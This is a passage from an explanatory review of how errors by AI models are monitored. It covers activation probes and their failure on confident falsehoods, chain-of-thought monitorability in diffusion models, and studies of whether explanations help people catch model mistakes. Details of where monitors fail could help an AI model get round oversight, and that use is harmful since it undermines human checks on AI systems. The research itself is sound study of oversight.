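Carmichael then applied the probes to whole answers without retraining them. Three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, answered questions about given passages, questions from medical exams, and questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each answer's score was the average of its tokens' scores. When each monitor flagged 20 per cent of the answers, errors that only the probe caught made up 10.9 to 13.4 per cent of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. The share was lower for Phi-3 Mini on the passages (6.6 per cent) and the medical questions (4.1 per cent).

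The best of these results, 13.4 per cent, came from Qwen on the medical questions, where it got 40 per cent wrong. Random flags would also have done fairly well there. If confidence were useless, it would catch 20 per cent of the errors, and random flags would catch another 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8). If every answer that confidence flagged were wrong, it would catch half of the errors, and random flags would catch another 10 per cent. The probe's 13.4 per cent is between these values, so it doesn't show by itself that the probe did better than chance.

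The probes failed on confident errors, which people might most want to catch. Among TruthfulQA answers that the models gave with high confidence, the probe's AUROC for telling wrong from right was 0.499 on Qwen, 0.568 on Mistral and 0.556 on Phi-3 Mini, where 0.5 is chance. Carmichael concludes that the method detects failures to predict a token, not falsehoods that a model has learned and repeats fluently. This fits the way he trained the probes, since a model that has often read a popular myth may predict every word of it well, and its activations need not resemble those of a prediction failure.

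A probe's performance also depends on the text it was trained on. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45 to 75 per cent of their signal on ordinary web pages in six of seven models (all but Gemma 3 1B). Probes trained directly on web pages failed in five of the seven. On GPT-2 Small, the Wikipedia probe worked better on Python code than on Wikipedia (partial correlation 0.539 against 0.290), perhaps because a token such as a closing bracket is clearly right or wrong.

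### Similar studies

No one appears to have independently replicated Carmichael's study yet, though his code and results are public. Results from other 2026 work are mixed on whether activations reveal much more than the output does.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) examined diffusion language models, which write many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. The researchers trained probes to tell programs that pass their tests from programs that fail, comparing only attempts at the same problem so that a probe could not succeed by recognising hard problems. The best layer's AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models.

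Confidence did about as well as the probe. On DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and output entropy scored 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time like most language models, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the finished program scored 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the probe's best layer using the same scores they report, which favours the probe. They did not test whether the probe and confidence work better together than separately, which is closer to Carmichael's question.

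The strength of the signal also varied between models here. Among those that write one token at a time, Qwen3-Coder had a clear signal, while probes on GLM-4.5-Air scored close to probes trained on shuffled labels. Miglani and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

A probe may also succeed by detecting how difficult a question is, and Carmichael's two standard controls don't rule this out. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. When the baseline included each question's difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions of which questions a model would get wrong. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Activations might therefore help a monitor more in choosing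 between several attempts at a question than in predicting which questions a model will fail.

Early results in this area can also be fragile. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that a single direction in the activations detected wrong answers much better than output probabilities did. The paper was later listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that most of the advantage disappeared.

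*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a chain of reasoning would end in the right answer. At both model sizes tested, the probe missed failures caused by gaps in the model's abilities more often than near misses. Like Carmichael's results on TruthfulQA, this suggests that even a good average score for monitorability can hide large differences in how well a probe detects different types of error.

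### Monitoring the text instead of the activations

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared Gemma 4, which writes one token at a time, with DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model adapted from it. The paper first calculated each model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between states that people can read. This network-wide figure was 28.6 times as high for DiffusionGemma as for Gemma 4 if the states between its rounds of revision count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times as high if they count as readable. Tests supported counting them as readable, since the model performed as well when those states carried only a few likely tokens per position, and most of these tokens were guesses at the final text. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning and answers then did about equally well on both models at tasks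 such as detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. The comparison excluded six of the twelve planned tests, mostly because at least one model reacted too little to the change in its prompt. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder, and its long answers consisted of several blocks written in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. Engels and colleagues therefore caution that the result may not hold for a single block or for future diffusion models.

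Both this study and Carmichael's had to measure monitorability on actual decisions, because a model's design was not enough to determine it. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to publish this kind of evidence as they explore new designs, especially those in which models reason or communicate with each other through activations instead of text.

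## People as monitors: do simpler models help them catch mistakes?

Most of the monitors described so far are computer programs, but a person can also be a monitor. Much of the appeal of sparse, low-rank or modular networks is that a person could read them. Researchers have tested how well people catch mistakes by showing them single predictions, with or without an explanation of how the model reached them, and recording whether they notice the wrong ones.

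### Apartment prices from a visible or hidden model

The largest of these studies used models much simpler than neural networks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

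All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one. Differences in people's judgments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-feature model is a small example of weight sparsity, since its weights for the other six features are zero.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A control group had no model. The averages in the table come from the version of the study published in 2021 and cover the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

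| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
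| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the weights of the two-feature model made its output much easier for people to predict, but seeing all eight weights of the eight-feature model made its output harder to predict than seeing none. People who saw the two-feature model's weights followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights, although copying the model's output would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

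The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it prices a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights valued the three-bathroom apartment at about $1.43 million on average, closer to the model's mistaken price than the average of about $1.31 million from people who couldn't. The number of features did not seem to make much difference.

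A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

A further experiment tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. With the warning, it was $1.27 million in both groups.

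The participants were not property experts, and all the mistakes were of one kind. The researchers also inferred whether people had noticed a mistake from the prices they gave, rather than asking them. Still, the study separates using a readable model to predict failures from using it to catch them as they happen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading the weights and working out where the model would fail, much as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket-counting circuit. Seeing the same weights made it harder for participants to spot those failures.

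### A sparse last layer on a deep network

A neural network has too many weights to display in this way, but its last layer is also a linear model. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the rest of a trained network and replaced that layer with a sparse one. To fit the new weights β, they minimised the prediction error plus a penalty called the elastic net:

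λ × [(1 − α) × ½ × (sum of β²) + α × (sum of |β|)].

The second sum pulls every weight towards zero with the same force regardless of its size, so many weights end up at exactly zero. Raising λ sets more weights to zero. When an ImageNet classifier used only about 20 to 30 of 2,048 features per class, its accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent.

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the network's output. They showed online workers pictures of five features that the last layer used for a class, with their weights but without the class's name. The workers picked which of three photographs best matched the class. An answer was correct if the network also gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Workers were correct 63.0 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent with the original, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

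Part of the gap must arise because the pictures covered more of the sparse layer's decision, which is a real advantage of sparsity. Five features are roughly a fifth of those the sparse layer uses for a class, but only a quarter of one per cent of those the dense layer can use. The result also held when the network chose a photograph that didn't belong to the class, so the workers were predicting the network's behaviour rather than the correct answer.

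A second test used photographs that the network had misclassified. More than 30 per cent of the sparse network's errors disappeared when Wong and colleagues set a single feature to zero. They showed workers the strongest feature for the wrong class and the strongest for the right class, without naming either, and asked which patterns they could see in the photograph. The workers saw the wrong class's feature in 70.7 per cent of the photographs, and in 60.1 per cent they thought it matched better. With a random feature in place of the wrong class's, these figures fell to 16.6 and 10.6 per cent.

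The misleading pattern was often visible in the picture, which helps explain the errors but is less encouraging for monitoring. A person checking one of these predictions would usually find evidence for the wrong answer in the picture and might well accept it. Wong and colleagues did not ask anyone to say which predictions were wrong, and they chose the photographs using the correct labels, which a monitor wouldn't have.

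For text, the researchers read the sparse layers directly. One classifier of toxic comments had received extra training so that it would not treat mentions of religious or other groups as signs of toxicity. The researchers found from the sparse layer that it now treated them as signs of harmlessness. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse version had caught changed its classification 74.4 per cent of the time, and the original version's 62.2 per cent. Sparsity led people to a class of inputs on which both versions often fail, and a monitor could check for that class automatically.

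### Judging explained predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 small studies with 950 online workers in total and tested four ways of explaining an image classifier. GradCAM highlights the regions of a picture that contributed to an ordinary network's prediction. The other three are networks designed to be readable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions, ProtoPNet compares regions with typical patches from the training images, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

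In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that workers couldn't rely on knowing what a particular bird looks like. The table treats the workers as monitors and restates the results as errors caught and false alarms.

| Explanation | Pictures | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
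|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| BagNet | Birds | 42.4% | 24.4% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 37.2% | 34.0% |
| GradCAM | ImageNet | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 35.6% | 34.0% |

If the flags were random, the last two columns would be equal, and they nearly are in two of the six rows. Even with the best method, workers accepted more than half of the wrong predictions.

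Another task tested separately whether people could predict a network's output and whether they could recognise its mistakes. Workers saw four possible classes for a picture, each with its own explanation, and picked the class they thought the network had chosen and the class they thought was correct. On bird pictures that the network got wrong, workers with GradCAM explanations identified the network's choice 53.6 per cent of the time but the correct class only 26.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25. The explanations gave workers some help in predicting the network's choice but almost none in finding the correct class.

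ProtoTree shows that people can fail to catch a simple model's mistakes when its parts are hard to judge. Workers answered 86.5 per cent of practice questions about an ordinary decision tree correctly, so they understood how trees work. But when they could point to the first step they disagreed with, they judged only 52.8 per cent of ProtoTree's predictions correctly, no better than chance. Their ratings of how similar two image patches looked barely correlated with the network's (0.06).

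The study may be somewhat unfair to patch-based methods. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values and grouped the patches by class, although many of these networks don't reach decisions that way. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for its answers.

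### Answers from language models

More recent experiments test the explanations that language models write. These explanations are arguments for an answer and may not describe the computation that produced it. The experiments therefore reveal little about network structure, but they show how people react to an explanation when judging a single answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with a model's answer. Without an explanation, people rejected 21.8 per cent of the wrong answers and 32.8 per cent of the right ones. They rejected right answers more often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With an explanation, they rejected 17.2 per cent of the wrong answers and 21.8 per cent of the right ones. The explanations made people accept more answers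 of both kinds, so they raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer mistakes.

People did better with links to sources and no explanation, rejecting 31.8 per cent of wrong answers even though they clicked on a link only about 28 per cent of the time. They also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, one response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half.

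In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati studied answers that people can't check. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the accuracy and the share of right answers accepted.

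| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 42% | 25% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 48% | 35% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 45% | 24% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut, because people who read the full reasoning were just as accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Readers of the two-sided arguments caught more errors, though the difference of about 8 percentage points amounts to roughly eight answers per group. They also raised more false alarms, which would be a problem if errors were rare. Among 1,000 answers with 100 wrong, they would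 catch about 53 errors and raise 291 false alarms, while readers of the full reasoning would catch 45 and raise 216.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) also supports the idea that opposing arguments weaken a model's influence. People who first read arguments for both possible answers moved less towards the model's guess. Someone who started at even odds would have ended up about 74 per cent sure of the guess, compared with 83 per cent without the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments also made people more accurate when the guess was wrong. But there was no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

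A person's trust in an answer is poor evidence that they have checked the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed chains of reasoning and found that those who reported more trust and agreement tended to detect fewer flaws. This is a correlation, and people may have trusted an answer because they overlooked its flaws. Missing steps were particularly hard to notice, perhaps because readers filled them in.

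### Radiologists and other clinicians

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Radiologists who received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

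The study's other figures only partly support that conclusion. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It got 80 per cent of the cases right, compared with 75 per cent in the plain format, so the radiologists with explanations had slightly better advice. The step-by-step format still did better after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the format made no significant difference.

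The more relevant measure for monitoring is how often the radiologists followed wrong advice. They repeated a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0 to 30.6 per cent of the time in the plain format, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them reject errors. When they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, they followed a wrong first choice 63.3 to 80.0 per cent of the time. However, the wrong diagnoses differed between formats, and some may have been more tempting than others.

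Professional experience offers some protection against a model's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which probably encouraged trust. In another study, cited by *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

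### Why people can predict an output without doubting it

A person has to know a model's rule to predict its output, but needs a reason from outside the rule to doubt that output. In the apartment study, that reason was the number of bedrooms, which everyone could see on their screen but the two-feature model didn't use. Someone who applied the model's rule perfectly would get the same inflated price, so knowing the rule helps people catch a mistake only if they also ask what the rule leaves out.

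Following a rule may make its result harder to question. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who accurately predicted the model's output had committed to a high price before giving their own estimate. This can't be the whole explanation, because visible weights still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to predict the model's output.

Explanations can also make people more confident without good reason. On questions the model got wrong, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The workers in HIVE would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, even though the explanations had hardly helped them find errors.

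Another limitation of a sparse last layer is that it simplifies only the network's final step. A list of 20 features and their weights shows how the network combined them, but each feature is the output of all the layers below. A person can see that a feature for feathers was active without knowing what in the picture activated it. Wong and colleagues note that visualizations of features from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, and they took their published examples from networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. Tracing a decision through earlier layers takes much longer. Even in a weight-sparse transformer, a researcher needed about a day to work through one simple circuit.

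The explanations were most useful to people who could check them against something else. In Palod and colleagues' study, people seemed to benefit most from the model's reasoning when they were familiar with the problem, and from the two-sided arguments when they were not. Source links and contradictions also gave people something to check.

### What these experiments leave open about automatic monitors

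None of these experiments varied the sparsity, rank or modularity of a whole neural network and then counted the errors people caught. Wong and colleagues came closest, but they varied only the last layer and measured how well people predicted the output. Automated explanation scores don't replace such an experiment because they concern features, not individual decisions.

The results are also little evidence of how well programs can monitor a network. Seeing eight weights on a screen can distract a person, but a linear probe doesn't have this problem, and it can combine thousands of activations that mean nothing to a person. The network's activations may therefore contain a clear sign of an error even if people fail to find it using an explanation.

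In the first experiment of the apartment study, a program that flagged every apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms would have caught both overpriced apartments, whether or not the weights were visible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and warn the user. Their own warning worked, but they wrote it knowing which apartments were unusual and why. An automatic detector would also raise false alarms, and the experiment doesn't show how long people would keep taking its warnings seriously.
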